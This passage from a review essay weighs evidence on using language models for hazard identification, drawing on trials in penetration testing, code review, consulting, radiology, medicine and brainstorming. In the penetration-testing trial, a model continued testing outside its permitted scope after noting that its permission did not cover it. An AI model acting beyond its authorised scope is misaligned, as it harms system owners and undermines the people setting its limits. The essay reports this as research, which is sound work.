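In 18 of the 20 pairs, the assisted tester had both more findings and a higher score. Assisted testers reported more than twice as many High and Critical findings as unassisted testers, although these made up a smaller share of their total (61% against 73%). The highest individual score, however, went to someone working without the model.

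The longer lists took more checking. Reviewers rejected about 105 of the 411 candidate findings from the assisted testers (25.5%) and about 27 of the 139 from the others (roughly 19%). The rates are not very far apart, but the assisted testers' lists gave reviewers nearly four times as many bad entries to find and reject.

The assisted testers also took 505 actions outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by the unassisted testers. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505. Without those four and their partners, 11 of 16 assisted testers still went out of scope, compared with 2 of 16 unassisted ones. In one case, a tester picked an out-of-scope option from the model's suggestions, and the model kept testing there because of that choice, even after noting that the original permission did not cover it. Going out of scope would matter a great deal if a company let the model operate the controls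 of a working plant. It matters less for a hazard list, because listing hazards outside the system under study can't damage anything.

Yu and colleagues also ran the same model without a person, on the same network and with the same testing budget. It produced 22 findings, more than the average assisted tester, but never reached the internal network. This was a single run, so another might have gone better or worse.

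One tester's model reported that it had exhausted its attempts, but the tester asked for a broader search and the model found a way further in. Another tester accepted a similar assessment and stopped. A third moved the model away from an application where progress had stalled and got in through a different one, whereas the unsupervised model had stayed with the first application. An analyst faces much the same decision when a model reports that its hazard list is complete.

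The gain is probably smaller in hazard identification. A penetration tester has to carry out an attack to prove that a weakness exists, and a model that can write and run commands makes this much faster. Adding "flue blocked by a bird's nest" to a table takes a few seconds with or without a model, so the model saves little time. The tester also learns quickly whether an idea works, whereas the analyst may never find out whether a proposed hazard is real.

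### More coverage and more repetition

The assisted testers averaged 15.3 findings each, and these differed considerably from person to person. Together, the 20 assisted testers made 104 distinct findings, while the 20 unassisted testers made 62. The groups had 46 findings in common, so the 40 testers made 120 distinct findings in all. The unsupervised model added 8, for a total of 128.

The assisted group found 81% of those 128 weaknesses, and the unassisted group found 48%. Both figures are probably too high, because the 128 include only weaknesses that somebody found (statisticians can use overlaps in what people found to estimate how many everyone missed). But the assisted group clearly found more, which is the opposite of the feared outcome, in which each analyst's list grows while the team's combined list shrinks.

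Repetition also rose. Counting each tester's accepted findings separately gives about 306 reports for the assisted group (20 × 15.3) and about 112 for the other group (20 × 5.6).

| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from all 20 testers | about 306 | about 112 |
| Distinct findings | 104 | 62 |
| Reports per distinct finding | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Findings the other group lacked | 58 | 16 |

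Repetition increases with the number of reports anyway, so it doesn't by itself show that the model made the testers think alike. Once the group has found most of the weaknesses, a new report is likely to repeat one of them.

We can estimate the size of this effect with a simple calculation. Suppose there are 120 weaknesses, and each tester independently finds each one with the same probability, *p*. All 20 testers miss a given weakness with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰, so the group should find 120 × [1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰] weaknesses. For the unassisted testers, *p* is 5.6/120, or 0.047, so they should find about 74 distinct weaknesses and report each an average of 1.5 times. For the assisted testers, *p* is 15.3/120, or 0.128, so they should find about 112 and report each an average of 2.7 times.

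Repetition rises from 1.5 to 2.7 in this calculation, even though nobody influences anybody else. The real rise, from 1.8 to 2.9, is slightly smaller, so the extra repetition is not evidence that the model had a narrowing effect. The calculation can't rule out such an effect, because real weaknesses are not equally easy to find.

A fair test would compare the same number of reports from each group. Researchers would draw 112 of the 306 assisted reports at random, count the distinct findings, repeat this many times, and compare the average with the other group's 62. Ecologists use this method, called rarefaction, to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. An average well below 62 would mean that the assisted reports were more alike than the other group's.

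To tell which group's reports were more varied, researchers need to know how many testers reported each finding. The totals alone are consistent with either answer. If all 20 assisted testers reported the same 11 or so findings, and every other finding came from one tester, a random 112 of their reports would contain about 45 distinct findings. If each finding came from two or three testers, 112 reports would contain about 77. The unassisted group's 62 falls between these extremes.

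For a company deciding whether to give its testers a model, comparing groups over the same amount of time is more useful than comparing the same number of reports, and the assisted group clearly did better in the same amount of time. The comparison by number of reports becomes important if the company then cuts the team because each tester produces more. About seven assisted testers would write as many reports as 20 unassisted ones, but nobody knows whether those seven would find as many different problems.

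The routes people took give more direct evidence of narrowing. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal network, 12 went in through the same entry point. Two of the three unassisted testers who got that far used another route, which worked for none of the assisted testers. The model tried that route for only one assisted tester, who had told it to, and when the attempt failed it went in by the common route. The common route may have been the easiest, and three people are too few to show what unassisted testers usually do. But a company whose testers all used this model could easily have left the other route open.

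The 16 findings that only unassisted testers made are harder to interpret. Most were serious, with ten rated High and one Critical. But two groups of 20 people working under identical conditions would also each find things that the other missed. A few exceptional people could account for many of the 16, and the trial's top scorer was in the unassisted group. The combined total of 120 findings does not show that a mixed team is better, because it came from 40 people rather than 20. To test whether it is, researchers could draw teams of ten assisted and ten unassisted testers from the existing data and compare their distinct findings with the 104 from the fully assisted group.

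### Reviewers who looked where the model pointed

An earlier experiment on code review, in which one programmer reads another's work and lists its problems, gave a less favourable result. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems, such as duplicated code and logic errors, in a set of small programs and had 29 developers review them. The developers started some reviews from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a review listing every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as a model's work. There were 24 reviews of each kind, covering the same programs, which makes the groups easier to compare than the groups of security testers.

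Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 for those who started without one. But both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems, which outside developers judged to be more serious on average than the additional problems reported.

GPT-4's reviews contained 8.8 problems on average, of which the developers kept 7.1. They therefore added about 4.7 of their own, compared with the 7.7 that unassisted developers found. Part of that drop is harmless, since a developer has no reason to add a problem that is already on the list. But the unassisted developers commented on 484 different lines of code in total and the GPT-4 group on only 371, about 23% fewer, even though the GPT-4 group reported more problems. Individual reviews covered roughly as many lines in either group, so the assisted developers tended to look at the same code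 as each other.

This is narrowing across people. Lines of code are a rough measure, since a comment can cover one line or thirty. But the pattern fits what Tufano and colleagues saw in the reviews, where developers concentrated on the places GPT-4 had already marked.

Two differences may explain why the security testers covered more ground as a group while the code reviewers covered less. The security testers had a newer model that could keep investigating for hours. Each of them also worked with it in separate sessions and could direct it somewhere new, whereas everyone who reviewed a given program with GPT-4 started from the same fixed review. A safety team that generates one hazard list and gives it to every member is repeating the code review arrangement. Even separate sessions may not be enough to keep people's findings varied, since 12 testers used the same entry point.

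The reviewers who received the complete list usually reported all the planted problems. So relying on a list does little harm if the list is complete, but an analyst cannot know whether it is. The complete list did not save time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Automated comments may not save time outside the laboratory either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments, but changes took longer on average to close.

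### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

In both experiments, the model's main fault was leaving things out. A model can also lead people to a wrong conclusion they would not have reached alone. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) tested this with 758 management consultants, who worked without a model, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting.

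About half of the consultants developed a new shoe, in 18 tasks that ranged from listing ideas to writing a press release. Graders gave work done without GPT-4 an average of 4.4 out of 10, and work done with it 5.7 to 5.9. Consultants who had done worse on an earlier task gained the most, but the stronger ones gained too.

The others had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. Without GPT-4, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the training. The training may have made people trust the output more readily, although the difference between the two assisted groups is not firmly established.

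Graders who did not know the right answer also judged how clear and persuasive the recommendations were. They gave assisted consultants higher marks than unassisted ones, even among those who had chosen the wrong brand. This is worrying for reviewers of hazard analyses, because a well-written table could hide that its author never took in the site notes.

The interview notes are like the local information in a hazard analysis. An analyst who relies on a model given only the water heater's manual could do worse than an analyst who starts by talking to the tenants.

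The experiment can't show how often this happens, because it used a single case designed so that GPT-4 would fail without careful guidance. Newer models may well solve it. But the consultants were working on familiar kinds of problem, with their professional standing at stake, and many still did not notice that they should trust the model less on this one.

### Better than a person, or better than both?

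The construction trial compared people using a model with people working without one. Yu and colleagues also ran the model alone, and it produced more findings than the average assisted tester. The result therefore depends heavily on the comparison chosen, as it does across a much larger body of research.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To pool experiments that used different scales, the paper expresses each comparison as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

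On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone, and the gain was fairly large (*g* = 0.64). But the combination did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

Results varied widely around these averages and depended largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

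The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as text or images, it did better (*g* = 0.19), but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two types of task is better supported. Listing hazards is closer to creating something and rating them is closer to a decision, so there is some reason to expect a model to help more with listing than with rating. But few of these experiments involved open-ended work, and the most recent are from mid-2023, so they are weak evidence about current language models.

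The penetration-testing trial shows both patterns. The model alone produced 22 findings, far more than unassisted people did, while the average pair produced 15.3. Only 3 of 20 people reached the internal network alone, and the model failed in its one run, but 13 of 20 pairs succeeded. If hazard identification works the same way, an analyst adds little by trimming and rewording a long list of standard hazards, and would do better to tell the model where to look next and follow up the leads it drops.

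In nearly all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), it is poorly understood when this arrangement does better than either the person or the AI alone, but the gains are well documented when the two judge independently and a statistical rule combines their answers. Hazard lists have no exact equivalent of such a rule, but an analyst can still write a list before seeing the model's.

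## Who should go first, the person or the model

An analyst can bring a model into a hazard analysis at different points. In a model-first analysis, the analyst corrects and extends a list of hazards the model has made. In a person-first analysis, the analyst finishes a list before asking the model what is missing. With independent lists, the analyst and the model each make a list without seeing the other's, and someone merges the two. An analyst can also give the model only clerical work, such as formatting tables and filling in templates.

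Letting the model go first produces a draft in minutes, but research on anchoring and fixation suggests that this order is the most likely to narrow what the analyst considers. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) expresses this concern in formulas and concludes that analysts who start from a model's list will usually do worse than if they had worked alone. The formulas depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Experiments on order only partly support the conclusion, and in several of them people did better when the model went first.

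### Four ways a draft could narrow the search

Siddique proposes four reasons why an analyst who reviews a model's list may fail to find what it lacks, and gives each an assumed size:

- The model's list suggests what counts as a hazard. If every entry for the water heater is a component fault, the analyst may not think of tenants turning up the thermostat. Siddique assumes that 80% of hazards stay within the analyst's reach.
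- Checking the model's entries uses up time. Siddique assumes that checking takes 70% of the effort and leaves 30% for finding anything new.
- Analysts may doubt a hazard that the model did not mention, and drop it. Siddique assumes that they keep 70% of such hazards.
- Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule. Siddique assumes that they cut the analyst's time by 40%, leaving 60%.

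Siddique multiplies these four factors (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) to get about 0.10. An analyst who reviews a model's list would therefore have only about a tenth of their usual ability to find the hazards the model missed.

Suppose a system has 100 real hazards, of which the analyst would find 85 alone and the model 65. If the model goes first, all 65 of its hazards stay on the list. The analyst working alone would find about 30 of the other 35. If seeing the model's list reduces that to a tenth, the analyst adds only 3, and the final list has 68 hazards, 17 fewer than the analyst would have found alone.

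In a person-first analysis, the analyst's 85 hazards stay on the list and the model looks for the other 15. It would normally find about 10 of them, but Siddique assumes that seeing the analyst's list cuts this by 30%, to about 7. The analyst then accepts 70% of those, or about 5, which brings the list to 90.

The table gives the formulas for all four arrangements. Here *h* is the share of hazards an analyst finds alone, *m* is the share the model finds, *n* is the number of analysts, and *s* is the 0.10 calculated above.

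| Arrangement | Expected coverage | Siddique's example |
|---|---|---|
| Model-first | *m* + (1 − *m*)[1 − (1 − *sh*)ⁿ] | 68% |
| Independent lists | 1 − *cb* − (1 − *c*)(1 − *h*)ⁿ(1 − *m*) | 88% |
| Clerical work only | *h*(1 − *ed*) | 84% |
| Person-first | *h* + (1 − *h*)*a*(1 − *r*)*m* | 90% |

For independent lists, *c* (0.3) is how strongly the analysts' and the model's omissions are correlated, and *b* (0.4) is the chance that they all share a blind spot. In the person-first formula, *a* (0.7) is the share of the model's new hazards that the analyst accepts, and *r* (0.3) is how much the analyst's list limits the model.

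The clerical formula allows for the model making a safety judgement by mistake. For example, while tidying a table it might merge "gas supply interrupted" with "gas pressure low", although only the first lets unburnt gas into the room when the supply returns. Siddique gives such mistakes a 3% chance (*e*) and assumes that they affect half the hazards (*d*). Clerical use can't raise coverage above the analyst's 85%, because the model contributes no hazards. Siddique estimates that it saves 30% of the time spent on clerical work. The formula doesn't count that saving, so clerical use would look better if the analyst spent the saved hours looking for hazards.

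### Checking the formulas

Siddique acknowledges that the values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety work, but expects the main conclusions to hold across a wide range. Working through the formulas gives several reasons to doubt this.

The 88% for independent lists comes from three analysts and a model, while the 68% for model-first comes from one analyst and a model. Model-first rises to 73% when three analysts review the model's list, and independent lists fall to 84% with one analyst. Three analysts would reach 87.8% without a model and 87.9% with one. In this example, the model adds almost nothing to independent lists, and the high figure comes from having two more people.

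The 84% also can't be right, because the analyst finds 85% alone and merging in a second list doesn't remove anything from the first. The error arises because the formula subtracts 12 percentage points for shared blind spots, which should already be included in the 15% of hazards the analyst misses.

A simpler calculation avoids this. If the model finds 65% of the 15 hazards the analyst missed, and the analyst accepts 70% of those, the merged list has about 92 of the 100 hazards. This is two more than in the person-first example, but only because that example assumes a model finds less once it has seen the analyst's list.

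Siddique also calculates how good a model must be for a model-first analysis to match an analyst working alone. The paper gives 74%, but its formula gives about 84% with the example's values. This correction strengthens the case against model-first analysis, because the model would have to be almost as good as the analyst.

The person-first formula weakens that case by leaving out schedule cuts, which Siddique says affect person-first analyses too. If managers cut the time for the analyst's own list by the same 40%, person-first falls from 90% to about 67%, slightly below model-first. If they cut neither schedule, person-first stays at 90% and model-first reaches only 70%. So by these formulas, person-first is much better only when the analyst has enough time to write a proper list.

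Order also matters less as models improve. With a model that finds 90% of hazards, model-first finds about 91% in total and person-first about 92%. Once the model finds more than about 91%, model-first finds more hazards than person-first, because the person-first formula assumes that some of what the model could contribute is not used.

The assumption that checking takes 70% of the analyst's effort has the largest effect, lowering model-first coverage from 89% to 72% by itself. An earlier code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues suggests that the real loss may be smaller. Developers who started from GPT-4's review added about 60% as many problems as unassisted developers found, and part of the shortfall was probably problems that GPT-4 had already listed. Siddique's first three assumptions together would reduce the 60% to only 17%. However, some of the added problems may have been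 minor, and inspecting a line of code is easier than imagining a hazard.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Researchers have directly tested whether the person or the machine should go first in decision tasks, where people choose an answer and also see a machine's recommendation. Some of this work concerns cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. Requiring people to answer before they see the recommendation is also a cognitive forcing function.

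Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI system made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

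When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it at once followed it in 64% of their ingredient choices, compared with 48% for people who had one of the forcing steps. The forcing steps raised the share of correct ingredient choices on these questions from 8% to 27%. But people who had no AI system chose correctly 49% of the time, so the forcing steps recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

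Across all questions, the forcing steps made almost no difference (57% correct, against 56%), so people who did better when the suggestion was wrong must have made less use of the right suggestions. The three forcing steps worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short wait. People who said they enjoy demanding thinking benefited most clearly, so a company can't assume the step will help every analyst.

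Another experiment found a similar pattern with text written mostly by a language model. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly divided 240 trainee teachers into groups that judged first, saw the recommendation first, or had no recommendation. They worked through 12 classroom problems, and half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading. When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason for it were 1.9 times as high for trainees who judged first. When it was sound, their odds were 0.82 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

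Whether answering first is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answering first raises accuracy by 20 percentage points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the advice is right. It then improves accuracy overall only if the advice is wrong more than one time in five. Models have often rated risks poorly, which is a reason to hide a model's risk scores until the analyst has chosen their own.

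### Expert radiologists

The participants in those experiments were not experienced professionals, who may be harder to influence. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw an AI system's results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's results and could then revise them.

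Radiologists who saw the system's results from the start reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. The gap was mostly in less urgent findings (76% against 65%) and was small for findings that needed immediate care (67% against 65%). If analysts also think harder about the worst hazards, a model's list may influence them less on those hazards than on routine entries.

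The model-first radiologists were 91% accurate overall, the others 90%, and the system alone 94%. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the model-first group was slightly more accurate when the system was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). The model-first radiologists also agreed more with one another. This agreement helps when they are right, but a safety team relies on its members to notice different things.

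Radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with the system. If hazard analysts behaved the same way, most of the model's suggestions would go unused when the person went first, and Siddique's 70% acceptance rate would be far too high an estimate. But analysts may be more willing to add a hazard than radiologists are to reverse a diagnosis, because adding an entry doesn't require them to admit a mistake.

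The radiology results are less informative about omissions. When the system did not flag a finding, model-first radiologists reported it 7% of the time and the others 8%, a difference too small to suggest that seeing the system's results first made radiologists overlook what it had missed. But most of the unflagged findings were absent, and all 33 possibilities were on the screen. A hazard analyst has no complete list to work through, so a gap in the model's list could have a much larger effect.

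### Better results with the model first

The strongest evidence for letting the model go first comes from medicine. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that gave 70 American physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Some physicians saw an analysis by a customised GPT-4 from the start. Others first wrote their own answers using ordinary reference sources, then saw the model's analysis and could revise their answers.

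Physicians who used the model first scored 85% on average, and those who used it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the model-first group scored about 9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would decide a patient's treatment, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Both orders were much better than no model. The physicians in the second group averaged 75% before they saw GPT-4's analysis. Seeing it improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. They responded to late advice much better than the radiologists did (5%), perhaps because GPT-4 explained where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, while the radiologists saw only flags and confidence scores.

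GPT-4 alone scored 87% and the physicians scored 75%, so following GPT-4 was usually a good idea. The same may be true for an analyst assessing a standard water heater, because the model can list many common faults. In an old building with unusual pipework, the analyst may know much more than the model can provide, which would make starting from the model's list less useful.

The trial may also have put the person-first order at a disadvantage, because the model largely repeated the physician's diagnoses instead of offering a second opinion. Physicians pasted their answers into GPT-4 along with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not.

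This supports Siddique's assumption that a model finds less once it has seen the analyst's list, although it doesn't measure the loss in hazard work. The analyst can easily avoid this loss by giving the model the system description in a new session, without the list, and comparing the two lists afterwards.

### Early suggestions in brainstorming

Brainstorming is closer to hazard identification than diagnosis is, because people have to think of the possibilities themselves. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Momentum Transfer*, asked 247 people for ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities, in two rounds of five to seven minutes. Some saw two or three suggestions from GPT-4 at the start, some saw them only before the second round, and some saw none.

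Experts gave the highest ratings to the final ideas of the groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions early. The best of these groups averaged 6.01 out of 7, compared with 4.94 for people who saw no suggestions, and the groups that saw them late came in between. The early groups also stayed closest to the suggestions. The late groups changed direction more between rounds, but they moved towards what GPT-4 had suggested. They had only one short round to use the suggestions, while the early groups had two.

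In *Timing Matters* (Qin et al., 2025), people thought of supporting points for claims about health, using a model either before or after producing ideas of their own. Only the people who started with the model converged on its suggestions. Together, the two experiments suggest that using a model early can improve individual ideas while making people think more alike.

Among brainstorming studies, a larger experiment on teams gives the strongest support for using the model early. In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 148 teams of three designed products in 40 minutes. They spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 choosing and developing the best ones, and 10 on a final check. Some teams could use the model DeepSeek V3.2 only while collecting ideas, and others only while choosing and developing them.

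Experts scored proposals 4.88 on average when teams had the model early, 4.52 when they had it late, and 4.39 when they had none. Teams that had the model throughout did as well as those that had it early. Teams with early access had about 20 written ideas to choose from, compared with about 4 for teams with no model.

However, only 1.3 of those 20 ideas were the team's own, while teams without a model wrote down 3.9. This two-thirds drop is direct evidence that people contribute less when a model starts. The drop may be overstated, because the model could read the team's chat and the researchers credited the model with any idea that matched its output. If a member suggested a folding pet carrier and the model repeated it, the idea no longer counted as the team's.

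The scoring also suits product design better than hazard identification. It averages the quality of a team's proposals, which makes sense for a design team that wants a few excellent ones, but an analyst wants every real hazard, including dull ones such as a worn seal. Teams with late access submitted 73% more proposals than teams with no model, and their total score was slightly higher than that of the early teams, although that difference could be chance. Judged by coverage, the late teams did not clearly do worse than the early ones.

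More important for safety work, Huang and colleagues also found that when teams got the model late, members more often put its suggestions into the submission without ever sharing them in the team chat. This happened to 9.6% of its suggestions, compared with 3.9% when teams got it early. Only 5% of the late teams' final text matched anything from before they got the model, although they had been told to develop their first ideas.

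A safety team could make the same mistake by asking a model for extra hazards the day before a review meeting. Someone pastes six new rows into the table, and nobody has time to check whether they apply to this heater. Even when people go first, the team should have the model's list before they start rating hazards and striking them out.

### When time is short

The best order may depend on how long people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to play city council members and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused. Participants read seven documents and wrote an essay defending their decision. Each had either 10 or 30 minutes and was allowed to question GPT-4o about the documents for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or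 none of it.

The score mainly counted valid arguments from a prepared list of everything the documents supported, so it measures coverage more closely than a creativity rating would.

| Average essay score | Model early | Model throughout | Model late | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the model early scored twice as high as those who had it late. With 30 minutes, those who had it late scored higher. Each difference among the 30-minute groups could be due to chance, but the evidence is strong that the effect of timing changed with the time available.

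The extra 20 minutes were much more useful to people who had started alone. They produced about two more arguments that GPT-4o had not given them (1.8 with late access and 2.1 with no model). People with early access produced only 0.28 more, even though they worked without the model for the last 20 minutes. This looks like the narrowing that Siddique describes.

People with 30 minutes and late access to the model made roughly as many arguments as people without it, but their essays were less one-sided. Reading the model's answers last seems to have shown them what their own case left out. An analyst who has written ten hazards about the water heater's burner and none about its plumbing could benefit in the same way.

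Time pressure can also make people check less. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for imaginary aliens. Under time pressure, people were quicker when they saw a recommendation before answering, but they also followed more of the wrong ones. People without time pressure did not show the same contrast. Those who relied too heavily on recommendations in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second half, so a team leader could ask those people to answer before seeing the model's recommendation.

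An analyst in a hurry who starts with the model may get a longer list of hazards, but will probably miss more of the model's errors.

### Fast drafts and shorter schedules

A model's speed can create time pressure. Siddique describes how a manager who sees a draft appear in minutes might cut an analysis from 40 hours to 24. The finished table looks as good as before because nobody can see that hazards are missing, so the manager cuts the schedule again. Some vendors already advertise savings of 60 to 80% in safety certification work.

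Siddique offers no data on how often managers do this. If they do, Zhi and colleagues' results suggest that one cut to analysts' time could lead to another. Analysts with less time would do better by starting from the model's list, and their reliance on it would make the next cut seem reasonable. A team can guard against this by agreeing on the analyst's hours before anyone sees a draft.

In the experiments, having the person answer first added little time. The radiologists took an average of about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order. The physicians took 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 when the model did, a difference that could be due to chance. After Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the person-first average rose to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than the model-first average.

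A physician can write three diagnoses in a few minutes, but a proper hazard list for a chemical plant can take a team days. The team has to do all of that work whether it writes its list before the model or independently of it. With independent lists, someone also has to match up the entries, which Collier and colleagues found laborious even for household products. The model adds almost no delay, since it can run while the analyst is working.

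### Choosing an order for each part of the work

No published trial seems to have compared these orders in a hazard analysis, so any recommendation has to rest on evidence from related tasks. When there is enough time, the safest choice is for the analyst and the model to list hazards independently. This keeps each one's framing from influencing the other, and Everett and colleagues' trial shows that shielding the model from the analyst's framing matters too. The main risk is that the analyst, like the radiologists, dismisses whatever the model adds. Requiring a written reason for each rejected hazard would make that harder to do by habit.

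Starting with the model is reasonable when time is very short, or when the model is clearly a better source than the analyst on the type of system. The analyst should then set aside part of the time to look for hazards that are not on the model's list, because people who start with a model don't seem to search much further even when they have time left.

A team can use a different order for different parts of the analysis. Siddique recommends choosing an arrangement for each activity according to the knowledge it needs. For the water heater, the analyst could start from the model's list of ordinary valve and sensor faults, which are much the same in any building. For the flue, the maintenance history and the tenants' habits, the analyst should visit the building and write a list before reading the model's suggestions.

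## What to ask the model for

The obvious request is for fully described hazards, such as "the temperature sensor reads low and the tank overheats". The analyst could instead ask the model for categories to search, such as installation or maintenance, or for questions to consider, such as who can reach the thermostat. Once there is a list of hazards, the analyst can ask the model to criticize it.

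No published experiment seems to have compared these requests in a hazard analysis. Researchers have compared similar requests in brainstorming, where people used models to invent products, write essays or find new uses for everyday objects. The form of the request affected how much people thought for themselves and how varied their ideas were. But some of the advice from these studies, such as asking for the most novel ideas, would be bad for a hazard analysis.

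### Better ideas that are more alike

In 2024, Doshi and Hauser reported that GPT-4 made individual stories more creative but less varied as a group. The same year, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues reported that people who used an AI image generator showed more design fixation.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) later combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found the same trade-off. People who used generative AI had somewhat more creative ideas than people who did not (*g* = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (*g* = −0.86). If diversity scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means the average assisted idea is less distinctive than about 80% of unassisted ones. Only a minority of the studies measured diversity, so there is less evidence for the diversity figure.

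Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed data from earlier brainstorming experiments. In one, according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas from people with ChatGPT, 94% shared concepts with others, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas from people without ChatGPT were all unique. Across five experiments, ideas were significantly less diverse with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons. Lee and Chung, who ran the original experiments, replied that they had designed the tasks to test individual creativity, not the variety of a group's ideas.

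Most of these researchers measured diversity with embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that a computer can calculate how similar two texts are. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, argue that this exaggerates the gap in diversity between people and a model, because a model words everything in a similar style. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37 for similarity, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71. When Deng and colleagues sorted ideas into categories by meaning, the gap remained but was only a third to a half as large.

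Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) checked the same problem in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* by having a model reword all 400 human and AI ideas they were comparing. Between 80% and 90% of the gap remained. The two checks give different estimates of how much the wording matters, but both show a real difference in content.

Wording is an even bigger problem with hazards, as the similarity scores for HAZOP worksheets showed, so counting the kinds of hazard in a list is safer than comparing the texts.

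### Finished ideas or strategies

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is less likely to narrow a person's thinking if it suggests ways of searching without giving any answers. Its two experiments involved 1,100 people, 460 of whom did a brainstorming task. They had two minutes per object to think of unusual uses for things such as a tyre or a table. For the first three objects, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, another saw seven strategies, and a third had no help. The strategies followed SCAMPER, a creativity method in which people substitute, combine or adapt parts of a thing. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and worked on a fourth object without help.

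While help was available, the three groups' ideas were about equally original. But people given strategies wrote fewer ideas than people without help, and each person's ideas were more similar to one another. People given finished ideas showed neither effect, perhaps because they made little use of them. They saw seven GPT-4o ideas on the screen for each object but submitted nearly two fewer on average, and their ideas were about half a point less original than GPT-4o's on a five-point scale.

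In the final round, people who had seen strategies were less original than people who had never had help, and their ideas remained more similar, both within each person's set and across the group. People who had seen finished ideas did not clearly differ from either of the other groups. The result for strategies is direct evidence that a model's help can narrow what people later do without it, although the final round came only a minute after the help.

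The other 640 people solved word puzzles with a single right answer. Those who had received hints from GPT-4o later scored about 11 percentage points lower when working alone than those who had received no help.

These results are a reason for caution when asking for categories, but not a good reason to avoid asking for them. Two minutes is very little time to read and apply seven strategies. Kumar and colleagues suggest that using the same strategies on different objects may have led people to similar results. A HAZOP team deliberately applies the same guide words to every part, and it has hours or days to do so.

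A model's list of categories may leave one out. If it suggests burner, tank, controls and pipework, the analyst may search all four thoroughly and never think about the tenants. Similarly, people who saw a diagram of car faults with some branches removed overlooked the missing branches. An analyst who writes down some categories before asking for the model's depends less on either set.

### Rewriting, suggesting and asking

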